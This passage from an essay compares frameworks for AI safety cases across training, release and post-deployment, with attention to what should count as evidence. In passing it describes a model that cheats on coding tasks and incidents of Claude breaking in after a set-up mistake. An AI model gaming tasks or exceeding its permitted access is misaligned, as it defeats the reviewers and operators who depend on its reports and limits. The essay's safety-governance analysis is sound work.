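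Suppose reviewers of a training run learn that the model sometimes cheats on coding tasks, and they accept this because the model is working in a sealed environment. Six months later, another team writes the case for releasing the model, which will then work outside that environment. Unless someone tells the second team about the cheating and why the first reviewers accepted it, the team has no reason to reconsider that decision.

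The two sides disagree less than this criticism suggests. Clymer et al. say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* uses deployment as its main example, but also recommends cases for deciding whether to start a training run and for managing risk throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this and complain mainly that the treatment is brief. Their own example also divides the argument by stage, with separate controls for development, deployment and post-deployment. However, all of these support one top claim, that the system does not lead to a catastrophe, so if a premise about training fails, the claim about the released model loses its support too.

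They disagree more over what should count as evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the developer to explain what it did about each danger. In their weapons example, the training data contains relevant information and is too large to clean completely. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds a further safeguard for those that still get through, and names somebody who accepts the remaining risk.

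Such a record would also help predict how long an inability claim will last. A developer who has only a low score doesn't know what might raise it, but one who removed most of the papers on a dangerous technique from the training data has a likely explanation for the score, and knows that a search tool could give the model those papers.

Feakins and colleagues also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that the opposite may be true. The break-ins by Claude support this view, because a set-up mistake like the one behind those incidents does more damage when the model is more capable.

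There are good reasons to keep a separate case for release. Executives and regulators need a finished document to accept or reject on a particular day, and a case that is always under revision can leave it unclear what they approved. "Retirement" is also hard to define for AI, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take the model out of use the way an airline can scrap an aircraft.

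Habli and colleagues would also widen the case by making the argument about the model one part of a case for the whole system that uses it. In the hospital, the developer's argument would then support the case for the triage assistant, and an update to the model would reopen both. Reopening the hospital's case depends on the developer telling the hospital about the update.

Cases for training runs, which OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for, close part of the gap. They require people to examine a model while it is still easy to change, and they create some of the records that Feakins and colleagues want. They don't cover the years after release, and a release team could still ignore them. Developers could prevent that by starting each case with a list of the assumptions and residual doubts accepted in the previous one, and saying which still hold. In Europe, developers could add the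 conditions under which a justification would fail, which they are already expected to state under the EU code.
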